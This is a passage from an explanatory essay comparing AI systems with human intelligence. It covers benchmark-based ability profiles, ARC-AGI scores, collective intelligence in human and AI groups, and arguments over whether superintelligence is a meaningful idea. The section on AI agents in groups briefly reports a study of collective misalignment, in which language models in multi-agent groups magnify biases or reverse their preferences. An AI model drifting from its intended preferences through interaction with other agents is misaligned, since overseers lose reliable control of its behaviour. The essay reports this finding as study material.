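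With so little data, many arrangements of abilities and loadings explain the scores equally well. The researchers therefore made two assumptions. They ranked experts at least as high as generalists on every scale, and committees at least as high as their members. They also assumed that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the previous one, although the data could override this. Without these assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of scales. Adding the human ordering alone did not fix this, but adding both assumptions did.

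The assumption about experts is plausible for most tests, but it means that the model could not show, for example, that a group of chemists was worse than other graduates at puzzles. The finding that experts are at least as good as generalists on all four scales therefore comes from this assumption, not from the data.

| Scale | Benchmarks that define it | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
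| Abstract puzzles | ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge | Graduate-level science questions | Above all nine groups |
| Long practical tasks | Software repair and freelance work | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering tests | BoolQ and similar sets | Below people, but without scores for the newest models |

Models lead people by a wide margin on some science tests. On questions about hazardous chemistry, the best model scored 81 per cent and people with doctorates in the field scored 43. The researchers think that such tests reward wide recall more than skill at doing science. The low human score supports this view, since a working chemist doesn't need to remember facts from every branch of the subject. The human lead on the older tests means very little, because the tests that define the scale were last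 run on models from mid-2024 or earlier.

The four runs that placed the human groups differently fitted the scores as well as the other six. On average, they placed the nine groups 2.71 units lower on practical tasks and 0.71 higher on puzzles. In those four runs, the best AI models are below average people on puzzles and close to overtaking every human group on practical tasks. The human groups hardly moved on scientific knowledge, so the AI models' lead there is much better supported than the statistical model's other comparisons. More human scores on practical tasks would help most, because only a handful exist. One is the 72 per cent scored by people who did not know the software on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer.

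### Consultants, researchers and open-ended work

Benchmarks test abilities separately, but most jobs combine them. The best-known evidence on uneven performance at work comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some had access to GPT-4 and others had no AI. On 18 tasks connected with launching a new product, the consultants with GPT-4 finished about 12 per cent more, worked about 25 per cent faster and produced better work than those without AI.

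Another task required consultants to combine spreadsheets with interview notes that changed how the numbers should be read. About 84 per cent of those without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those with it. The two kinds of task looked about equally hard, and the result shows that intelligent professionals could not reliably tell which tasks were beyond the system. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed this task so that GPT-4 would struggle, so the result doesn't show how often such failures occur in ordinary consulting. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a newer model might well solve that case.

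Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger systems in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, which would have been remarkable in 2023, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. Two case studies are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the researchers judging the work had already answered the questions in their own way. Still, the results are a reason not to infer that a system can do research because it can write the software for it.

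### Measuring how fast a system learns

A profile records what a system can do now, which may have taken an enormous amount of practice. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a beginner who learns to play chess well in ten games is more intelligent than one who needs ten thousand to reach the same level, if both started with the same knowledge.

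Such a measure needs tasks that nobody has practised. Each of Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles require no language and only basic knowledge, such as simple geometry and the idea that objects persist. Chollet, and later the ARC Prize Foundation that he co-founded, decided what the puzzles should cover and scored them with a single percentage, so ARC-AGI measures one chosen ability rather than a profile of several.

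*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) says that most approaches failed on the first version of ARC for five years. The winner of the 2020 contest got about 20 per cent by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, reached 87.5 per cent. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks whether this score showed intelligence or a limitation in the test, and says that o3 was not AGI. By 2026 the best verified scores were about 98 per cent.

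The foundation itself doubts that these scores reflect only efficient learning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 matched numbers to the colours used in ARC puzzles, calling 3 green and 6 magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. The model had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training. A developer could also have a model invent similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the successful ones, millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether deliberately or not. A high score after so much practice is still an achievement, but not the kind Chollet wanted to measure. The same doubt applies to the puzzle scale in the four-scale model, which depends heavily on ARC puzzles.

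ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Scores depend on how many moves a system needs compared with people, so trying things at random lowers the score. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on an earlier contest, the foundation hoped that this would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn.

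People can solve all of the games, but any one person might not be able to. The foundation tried each game on outside testers and kept only the games that met its standard for human performance. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, a panel of people together solved every puzzle, while the average test-taker solved about 60 per cent. An AI that scored 60 per cent would therefore be far below the panel but roughly level with the average test-taker.

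The best AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. The table uses results from the foundation's paper and its two later announcements, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (both 2026).

| Month in 2026 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

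A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The foundation uses the same standard harness for every company, so it treats 62.7 per cent as the fair comparison with other models. The second harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view from earlier in the game. Both results date from the same day, so the difference is not progress over time. The difference suggests that much of Astra's remaining difficulty lay in keeping track of a long game rather than in working out the rules.

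The right figure depends on the question. The standard harness is better for comparing one company's model with another's, but DeepMind's preference for testing whole systems would favour the 99.9 per cent figure if customers get the same features. Neither figure measures every kind of efficiency. The foundation counts only moves in the game, so a model can reason for hours between moves without lowering its score. Chollet's original idea also concerns knowledge and practice before the test, which the number of moves doesn't measure. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

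### Do the weaknesses last?

Results from the same test over time give the clearest evidence that AI's weaknesses shrink. AI took about five years to solve the first ARC-AGI puzzles, but the best score on ARC-AGI-3 under standard conditions rose from almost nothing to 62.7 per cent in six months. ADeLe scores also rose on every group of scales, with no sign of a plateau. For reasoning about new problems, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 0 out of 10 and GPT-5, released two years later, 7 out of 10.

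Each new version of ARC-AGI has again revealed a wide gap between people and machines. The foundation designs its tests to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" and calls the gap a moving target. As with Humanity's Last Exam, the low scores at launch are therefore partly due to how the designers chose the tasks. The scores show that AI systems still have some weaknesses, but not whether they have fewer than before or just different ones, because nobody counted the tasks that the designers rejected for being too easy for AI.

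*ARC-AGI-3* also predicts where weaknesses should last. According to the foundation, reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and a computer can check answers exactly. It argues that people's reasoning isn't tied to their knowledge of a field in this way. The contrast with people seems too strong, since a chess master reasons much better about chess than about law. But the prediction about machines fits a good deal of the evidence. Models have improved quickly at puzzles, games and the many programming tasks where a computer can check the answers. No program can check whether a research result is worth publishing, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed on this point.

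Newer models may do worse on a test that developers have no reason to prepare for. Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues measured how well models find short descriptions of data and predict what comes next. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he accepts that some newer models did worse than their predecessors, and attributes this to developers optimising for human-centred tests. He also objects to ARC-AGI because he thinks it requires a machine to behave like a person. His team's result is a reason to doubt that all abilities improve together, but it depends on his definition of intelligence and doesn't show that newer models are less useful.

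A model's profile can also remain uneven after people no longer lead on any ability. Suppose a person scores 70 on two abilities and a model scores 80 and 20. If the model later reaches 140 and 80, its scores are still 60 points apart, but it is ahead of the person on both. It is uncertain whether present systems are heading that way. The rising ADeLe scores are consistent with it, but they cover only written questions. To find out, researchers would need to choose a broad set of tasks without considering how well current models perform on them, then give the same tasks to people and to successive models for several years. DeepMind's framework could provide such a record once tests exist for all ten of its faculties.

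## Is an individual person the right thing to compare a machine with?

Most of the tests described so far compare a machine with one person, or with an average of people who worked alone. *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, 2026) calls this a category error, which means treating something as the wrong kind of thing, as when someone asks how much the number seven weighs. Celeste Rodriguez Louro is a linguist and Jennifer Rodger a biologist at the University of Western Australia, and their essay first appeared in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. If they are right, even the highest score against an individual can't show that AI has surpassed human intelligence.

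The argument has four main premises: human achievements are collective, human thought depends on having a body, training data come from a small part of the world's languages, and AI systems work in isolation. Each needs its own evidence, because one can be false while the others are true.

### Inherited knowledge and division of labour

Human achievements are collective. A student who solves a physics problem with calculus uses a method that other people invented and teachers passed on. Researchers call this cumulative culture, because each generation keeps much of what earlier ones learned and adds to it.

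*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes cultural evolution from cooperation. Cultural evolution stores results in textbooks, tools and proofs, so that later people don't have to repeat the work. Cooperation lets people specialise. Even if Einstein had had every earlier scientific text, he could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food.

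AI models already benefit from the knowledge people have recorded. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) link human achievement to the huge communities of knowledge that language made possible, and observe that chatbots now appear to handle language as well as people do. If language passes on so much of what people know, a model trained on written text acquires a good share of it. The student and the model therefore both bring inherited knowledge to a physics exam. The exam doesn't test the division of labour, since the student can't ask a colleague for help. It also doesn't test skills that people learn mainly by demonstration and practice, such as pottery.

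Rodriguez Louro and Rodger doubt that machines can build a culture of their own. They warn that models trained on the output of other models will amplify errors. But Genewein and colleagues point to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero could learn from its bad moves because the rules of chess determine who won, whereas no such rules identify the mistakes in a history essay. The warning therefore applies much more strongly to unchecked text than to games, proofs or computer programs.

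The essay also says that AI does not contribute to the cultural processes behind human intelligence. That seems too strong, because Genewein and colleagues list faster matrix multiplication methods among the results AI systems have produced. People can use and improve those methods whether or not the system understood what it was doing.

### Do groups have a general factor too?

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger cite studies of collective intelligence that they say consistently show groups can outperform even their most capable members under the right conditions. In the best-known study on the subject, *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues repeated Spearman's analysis with groups instead of schoolboys.

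In the first of two studies by Woolley and colleagues, 40 groups of three people spent up to five hours on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. The first factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation and the next for only 18. In the second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, the figures were 44 and 20 per cent. The researchers named the first factor c, by analogy with g.

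They then checked whether c predicted how well a group did on a further task, which was playing checkers against a computer in the first study and working on an architectural design in the second. Across the two studies, c correlated at only 0.15 with the average intelligence of a group's members. c was higher in groups whose members were good at judging people's feelings from pictures of their eyes, and in those that shared the talking more evenly.

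Later results were weaker. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) pooled results from 857 groups, including those in the first two rows of the table. Some of the samples also had IQ scores for individual members.

| Source | Groups | Correlation of c with the further task | Correlation of members' average IQ with the further task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woolley and colleagues, checkers | 40 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
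| Woolley and colleagues, design | 152 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Rowe and colleagues, all samples | 857 | 0.26 | |
| Rowe and colleagues, samples with IQ scores | 366 | | 0.06 |

The correlation of 0.52 comes from only 40 groups, so its 95 per cent margin runs from about 0.25 to 0.72. The low figures for IQ are also uncertain. Rowe and colleagues cite three earlier meta-analyses (pooled results from many studies) in which members' average IQ correlated at 0.28 with group performance. On that evidence, c and members' IQ scores predict group performance about equally well, though the tasks were not the same. Woolley and her co-authors reproduced c every time they tried, but every independent attempt failed at least in part.

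Riedl, Kim and colleagues, including Woolley, found strong support for c, a general factor of collective intelligence, in 22 studies of 1,356 groups (*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, 2021). Rowe, Hattie and Munro object in *High-performing teams* (2024) that all 22 studies came from the same research team, and that most of the published studies the 2021 paper left out disagree with its conclusions. In their own experiment, with 85 students in 29 groups, two factors fitted the data better than one. That sample is small, but Kommol, Riedl and Woolley also now favour a hierarchy, with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning (*The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, 2025). Research on individual intelligence similarly moved from Spearman's single general factor to Carroll's hierarchy.

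These studies support the essay less directly than it suggests. Woolley and colleagues compared groups with other groups, and did not test whether a group could beat its best member working alone. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* states in its abstract that groups often fail to achieve collective intelligence. The measure c is also a single number from a short battery of tests, close to the kind of narrow metric Rodriguez Louro and Rodger want to move beyond. Still, the research makes it plausible that a group's ability depends on how its members work together as well as how clever they are.

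### Learning without a body

Infants learn through touch, movement, imitation and shared attention, and the essay argues that these experiences ground later abstract reasoning. A language model trained on text has had none of them. How much this limits the model is an empirical question, because people write a great deal about the physical world. Someone blind from birth can learn from conversation that orange is closer to red than to blue, and a model can learn the same fact from text.

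Groups of people can also cooperate through text alone, without seeing or hearing each other. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* compared groups that talked face to face with groups that could only type. According to Rowe and colleagues' summary, the first factor accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in the 32 groups that talked and 41 per cent in the 36 that typed. The ability to infer what others are thinking predicted c equally well in both. The people who typed had spent their whole lives in bodies, so the experiment can't show that a mind could develop without one.

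Genewein and colleagues discuss a more specific argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. People take in and express information much more slowly than their brains process it, so they have to form compact models of the world and of each other that let a few words convey a lot. A computer can exchange information so quickly that it may never need such abstractions, and so may not acquire them. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data seems to produce AI models that can reason with human abstractions, but they don't know whether this is enough.

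Lawrence's argument usefully suggests that machines should struggle on tasks that require inferring a compact rule from a few examples. The early versions of ARC-AGI fitted that expectation. The rapid rise in scores since then suggests that developers can overcome the difficulty, at least for puzzles and games. The rise is much weaker evidence about practical skill in a kitchen or a hospital ward.

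### Ten languages out of seven thousand

According to Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, people speak more than 7,000 languages, but ten account for around 80 per cent of online content. The others would then average about 0.003 per cent each, and most have almost no presence online.

This gap matters more for some kinds of knowledge than for others. A model can learn the boiling point of ethanol from an English page as well as from a Finnish one. But if only the speakers of an unwritten language know how to use a local plant, or what counts as an insult in their community, a model trained on web text will probably not learn it. The essay is right that training data cover a narrow slice of humanity, and it is a mistake to treat a model as the sum of what people know.

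However, the premise does not weaken the comparison with an individual. Most people speak only a few languages and know little about most of the world's cultures. A leading model covers far more languages than almost anyone. Its coverage looks narrow only when compared with that of humanity as a whole, so the premise depends on having already chosen that comparison.

### AI agents in groups

The claim that AI systems work in isolation is the weakest of the four premises. It fits a chatbot that answers one user at a time, but developers also connect models into groups of agents (systems that can plan and use tools to complete a task). *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) describes such agents as coordinating through ordinary language, much as people do, and treats their exchange of messages as the basis of a collective intelligence.

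Interaction can make a group worse as well as better. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint and colleagues (2026) found that language models in a group can magnify their individual biases, develop new ones or reverse their original preferences. These effects did not grow in proportion to group size. For this reason, *Superminds Test* (2026) argues that researchers should measure a group's intelligence by giving it tasks rather than infer it from how much its members interact.

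A fair test also has to allow for cost, since ten agents may beat one simply by doing ten times as much work. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares a group with the same agents working apart on the same budget. Suppose that one agent solves a certain problem in 30 per cent of attempts. The chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

or 83 per cent. A team of five agents that solves the problem 60 per cent of the time is better than one agent. But it is worse than five agents working apart, provided that somebody can recognise the correct answer when it appears.

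By this standard, the evidence for AI teams is mixed. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment with 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising the models, all with the same tools and computing budget. It concludes that a strong model may do as well or better alone. In NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, performance on an artificial task improved as the number of agents rose to 16, then declined as it rose further to 128. The exact number at which performance peaks depends on the task, the model and how the agents communicate.

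Organisation affects how well groups of machines perform, as it seems to for groups of people. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) used eight language models to test groups of agents on 25 wildfire tasks. Results depended on both the model and how the group was organised. Medium-sized models did better than large ones under the researchers' own method. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) suggests that suitable prompts can turn a collection of agents into a coordinated group, but it calls for more evidence across tasks.

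Diversity is harder to achieve among machines, because a developer can create a thousand copies of a model that all make the same mistake. A majority vote among them would then be no better than one answer. Thomson Reuters describes an experiment in which teams that mixed different models beat teams that used only the newest one. Genewein and colleagues add that today's agents often specialise only superficially, since many are the same general model with different instructions. Their gains from teamwork therefore often come from working in parallel, whereas people also gain from years of training in different fields.

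Machines have some advantages that could eventually outweigh this. An AI system's developers can copy its memory along with its code. A thousand agents could therefore start work with everything that one of them has learned, whereas human organisations have to teach each new employee. No one yet knows whether such copying would make a group more creative or just more uniform.

### Is the comparison a category error?

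Groups of agents exist, but they may lack much of what Rodriguez Louro and Rodger mean by cooperation. Their essay mentions social bonds, shared moral reasoning and accountability, and a benchmark score for a team of agents cannot establish any of these. Accountability also matters in practice, because a scientist who publishes a false result can lose a job or a reputation, which gives other scientists some reason to trust what they read.

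Whether intelligence should be defined to include qualities such as moral accountability and lived experience is a philosophical question. The philosopher Daniel Andler, quoted by Polytechnique Insights, places comparisons between people and machines within functionalism, which in this context treats intelligence as the combined result of cognitive functions such as memory and reasoning. A functionalist can compare a person with a machine by what each accomplishes. Someone who includes moral accountability or lived experience in the definition may reject the comparison, but much of that conclusion comes from the definition, and better test results could not change it.

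The charge of a category error also conflicts with the essay's own evidence. Saying that a group can outperform its most capable member means comparing a group with an individual on the same task. If that comparison makes sense, a difference in kind doesn't by itself make a comparison meaningless. People can also sensibly compare how much a crane and a person can lift, even though only the person has muscles.

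The premises support a more modest objection, that an individual is too low a standard for claims about human intelligence as a whole. A company that wants to know whether software can do a translator's work has good reason to compare it with a translator. But testing a claim that AI can replace a research institute requires comparing the AI with an institute, including its specialists, equipment and procedures for catching mistakes. Fletcher and Khan similarly recommend asking which combination of models, tools, institutions and incentives could produce general intelligence, instead of which model is smartest.

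Some people who take superintelligence seriously already accept this higher standard. Genewein and colleagues compare AGI with a single person but superintelligence with large groups of experts. They allow that a superintelligence might itself be a collective of millions of instances. Researchers could test such a claim by giving teams of people and teams of agents the same long project, with equal time and money, and having independent experts judge the results without knowing which team produced them.

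## Does having many dimensions make superintelligence a meaningless idea?

Even if teams of AI agents beat teams of human experts at one project after another, some critics would deny that the machines were smarter than people. They think "smarter than people" has no clear meaning, because intelligence has too many sides. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence consists of many abilities.
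2. No one way of weighting the abilities is correct, so any total is arbitrary.
3. One mind is smarter than another only if it has a higher total.
4. So there is no fact about whether one mind is smarter than another.
5. A superintelligence is by definition much smarter than people, so the idea of a superintelligence has no meaning.

Kevin Kelly, who writes the technology blog The Technium, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that having many dimensions does make superintelligence a meaningless idea. If intelligence had one dimension, he says, people could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, but nobody has evidence for such a ranking. He says squirrels remember where they buried several thousand acorns, which is far beyond most people, though squirrels are less capable in other ways. He compares the ladder of intelligence to the old ladder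 of evolution, which had bacteria at the bottom and humans at the top. Biologists abandoned that ladder because every living species has been through the same three billion years of reproduction.

The best defence of the second premise is Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument that equally plausible formulas give very different totals. They think this would be true even of careful formulas that penalised gross incompetence at anything important. Using people as the standard doesn't help, because people lack some abilities too. They can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost any human plan would fail in the deep sea.

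The third premise, that being smarter requires a higher total, is the weak one. A system that is better than another on every ability is ahead however the abilities are weighted. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence refers to virtually all domains of interest, which a researcher could check one at a time, and doesn't mention a total. So superintelligence can be a meaningful idea even if the first two premises are true.

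Kelly himself predicts that no single machine will do everything people do better than they do it. That prediction might be right, but it makes sense only if people understand what such a machine would be. He argues that engineers have to make trade-offs, so a mind built to do everything will do each thing worse than a specialised one, just as, after 200 years of industry, no single machine outruns, outlifts and outcuts an average person. But this compares a general machine with specialised machines, and a superintelligence only has to beat people. It could lose to a chess engine and still beat the human world champion, or it could use the engine to choose its moves.

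Kelly also doubts that intelligence can grow without limit, and asks why people could not already be near the maximum. But superintelligence requires only some room above the human level. Chess and arithmetic clearly had such room, though other abilities may have less. Kelly's last objection is that even a superintelligence couldn't cure cancer by thought alone, because experiments on living cells take months or years however clever the experimenter is. Genewein and colleagues, who take superintelligence seriously, accept the same limit. It is a reason to expect slower results, but it doesn't affect whether such a system could exist. Kelly ends by admitting that he could be wrong and that somebody might yet discover a universal measure of intelligence.

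### Are people general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, attack the idea of generality instead. One of them is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. Like Gardner, they argue that evolution gave people a bundle of specialised abilities. People find walking easier than chess, but engineers found chess much easier to automate. Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, because programs that beat him are no longer difficult to write.

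Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with limited time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Each side has a point, since the first argument is about what brains could do in principle and the second is about what they do in practice. Neither makes superintelligence meaningless, and if people are narrower than they think, a machine needs less breadth to surpass them.

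Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method works best on every problem. Suppose a program has to guess the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, and every possible string is equally likely. Any method will then be right half the time. A program that looks for patterns guesses correctly when the last digit continues the pattern, but just as many strings break the pattern there. The theorem rules out a machine that beats all others at everything, but it allows one that beats people at the problems they face, most of which have patterns.

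Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system that met this goal could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system picks up new skills, which is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence. A machine that could learn to beat people at every human task would come very close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, so they reject little of that idea. Speed of learning doesn't produce a single scale either, because one system may learn languages faster while another learns physics faster. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open what makes a task useful, so they haven't settled which tasks count.

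### A scale for every possible task

The strongest case for a single scale is an attempt to find weights that aren't arbitrary, which would refute the second premise. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed such a scale in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use almost the same definition, so they disagree with Legg and Hutter only about whether one number can express this ability.

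An environment here is anything that sends an agent observations and rewards and receives its actions. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess. Almost any game, exam or job can be described this way.

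The measure combines an agent's results in all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be a program, an animal or a person.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
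- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on it too. The usual answer for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives those four numbers followed by 58.

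The next table applies the measure to three made-up environments. The last two columns show the reward that each agent earns.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess program | Simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple game | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Simple game | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.001 | 0.078 |

The simple learner scores 80 times as much as the chess program, though it can't play chess. A real description of chess would need far more than 10 bits, so the gap would be wider. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue below a program that does little more than keep a table of which actions have led to reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent, is at the top of their scale. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones and takes the action with the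 highest expected reward. The idea of a machine smarter than every human is clear on this scale.

### Why the weights are still a choice

No computer can calculate the score exactly. To confirm that a description is the shortest, you would have to know what every shorter program eventually produces, and no general method can predict whether a program will ever finish. AIXI is impossible to build for the same reason. This is a serious practical problem, but the score still has a meaning, since a shortest program exists even if nobody can identify it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) turned the formula into a working test by using random programs from a simple programming language as environments. The test behaved much as the theory predicts.

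The choice of programming language is a more serious problem. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Switching machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. That hardly matters for a description millions of bits long, but the weights are powers of two, so a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

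Hutter himself later showed how much the score can depend on the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call the score "entirely subjective". They describe an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward for ever and the other brings nothing. Somebody can design a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. Every agent that chooses the right action then scores above 0.999, however stupid it is, and every other agent scores below 0.001. They also prove that an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine, while AIXI can score close to the minimum on another.

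The natural reply is that nobody would use such a contrived machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) accepts that a suitable machine can make the score depend almost entirely on any one environment, and mentions choosing the machine with the fewest internal states as a possible remedy. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* reports that small changes to its language had little effect on the results, though it tested only one basic design. Leike and Hutter agree that their rigged machines are unnatural, but know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Someone could require a short translation into a standard machine, but would then have to choose that standard machine.

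Even with a sensible choice of machine, the measure would still favor simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on the simpler ones. Describing the work of a hospital or a law firm would surely take more than 100 bits, so the tasks people care about most would barely affect the score. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Dominitz and Manski reject the preference for simple environments altogether. They know of no serious reason to think that simple environments are more likely than complex ones, since the world contains both elementary particles and nations.

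Legg and Hutter have shown that it is possible to define a single scale for all possible minds, but not that theirs is the only reasonable one, because its weights depend on the choice of reference machine. Both worked on the DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues, which uses their score to illustrate a continuum of intelligence but warns that this use is "not literal". On balance, Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim that any total is partly arbitrary still holds.

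### Better at everything that matters

Dominitz and Manski describe how decision theorists handle a similar problem, choosing between several actions without knowing which of several situations is the real one. Almost everyone agrees on discarding any action that another one dominates across those situations. Among the remaining actions, some theorists prefer the one with the best average result and others the one with the least bad worst case, and neither group can prove the other wrong. Comparisons between minds look similar, because dominance settles some of them and the rest depend on what people want the minds for.

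No agent can dominate people at every conceivable task, however. Leike and Hutter prove that if the tasks include all computable environments, no agent dominates any other. For any agent, however bad, somebody can invent a game that rewards the choices it makes and punishes all others. Anyone who claims that machines surpass people therefore has to specify the tasks. Bostrom's definition mentions domains of interest, and Genewein and colleagues refer to tasks of human interest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would rightly call this restriction human-centred, but it seems reasonable, because anyone asking whether machines will surpass people at science, business or war is asking about human interests.

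Daniel Reeves, who writes a newsletter about AGI, defends this kind of comparison in *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, with help from the philosopher Kenny Easwaran. He draws on a satirical paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which argues that no machine could be larger than a person because "largeness" might mean height, weight or volume, and people differ on all of them. The argument is absurd because a cargo ship is larger than a person. Reeves proposes calling a system AGI once people can no longer find any way in which it is less capable than they are. That moment may be hard to pinpoint, just as it is hard to name the day a growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee.

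The joke works because a ship exceeds a person on every ordinary measure of size. It doesn't help with a closer pair, such as a tall thin person and a short heavy one, and today's AI models and humans are more like that pair. A definition that says "virtually all" also requires some judgement. If a system beat people at 97 abilities out of 100, whether it counted as superintelligent would depend largely on whether the other three were trivial, like whistling, or important, like noticing its own mistakes. That makes the boundary of superintelligence vague, but the same is true of many useful words, such as "bald" and "rich", which still have clear cases.

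Genewein and colleagues try to define a clear case of superintelligence. In virtually every field, the system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it must finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts have only the technology and knowledge of 2010. Without a fixed date, the standard would rise whenever people got better tools, and the experts could in theory match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. We could recognise such a system without deciding how much weight to give each field, although testing it directly would be very expensive.

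### Power may depend on a few abilities

Reeves concedes that even adult humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees in every way. He doesn't think this matters much, because people can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and chimpanzees survive only because people let them. He worries about a machine with that kind of power over people, whatever its weaknesses.

The economist Noah Smith goes further, arguing in *Superintelligence is already here, today* that AI became superintelligent when language models added roughly human skill with words and concepts to the speed and memory that computers already had. He says that humans took over the planet even though chimpanzees have better working memory and his rabbit has better hearing. A model can read a whole scientific literature in minutes and work on a proof without sleep. People may stay ahead in judgement and taste, or machines may match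 them without surpassing them, because people might already be close to the best possible at tasks such as choosing a restaurant.

Smith is right that AI systems can do mental work that no person can. AI's mathematics has become more impressive since he wrote. Genewein and colleagues cite a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI produced with AI, many of them in a form that a computer can check. But Smith's claim that superintelligence has arrived depends on a lower standard than Bostrom's, which requires greatly exceeding people in virtually all domains. The AI agents whose research the original researchers rejected this year don't meet Bostrom's standard. Goldfeder and colleagues cite claims in two articles, from 2023 and 2026, that AGI has already arrived, and they blame such claims on the many definitions of AGI.

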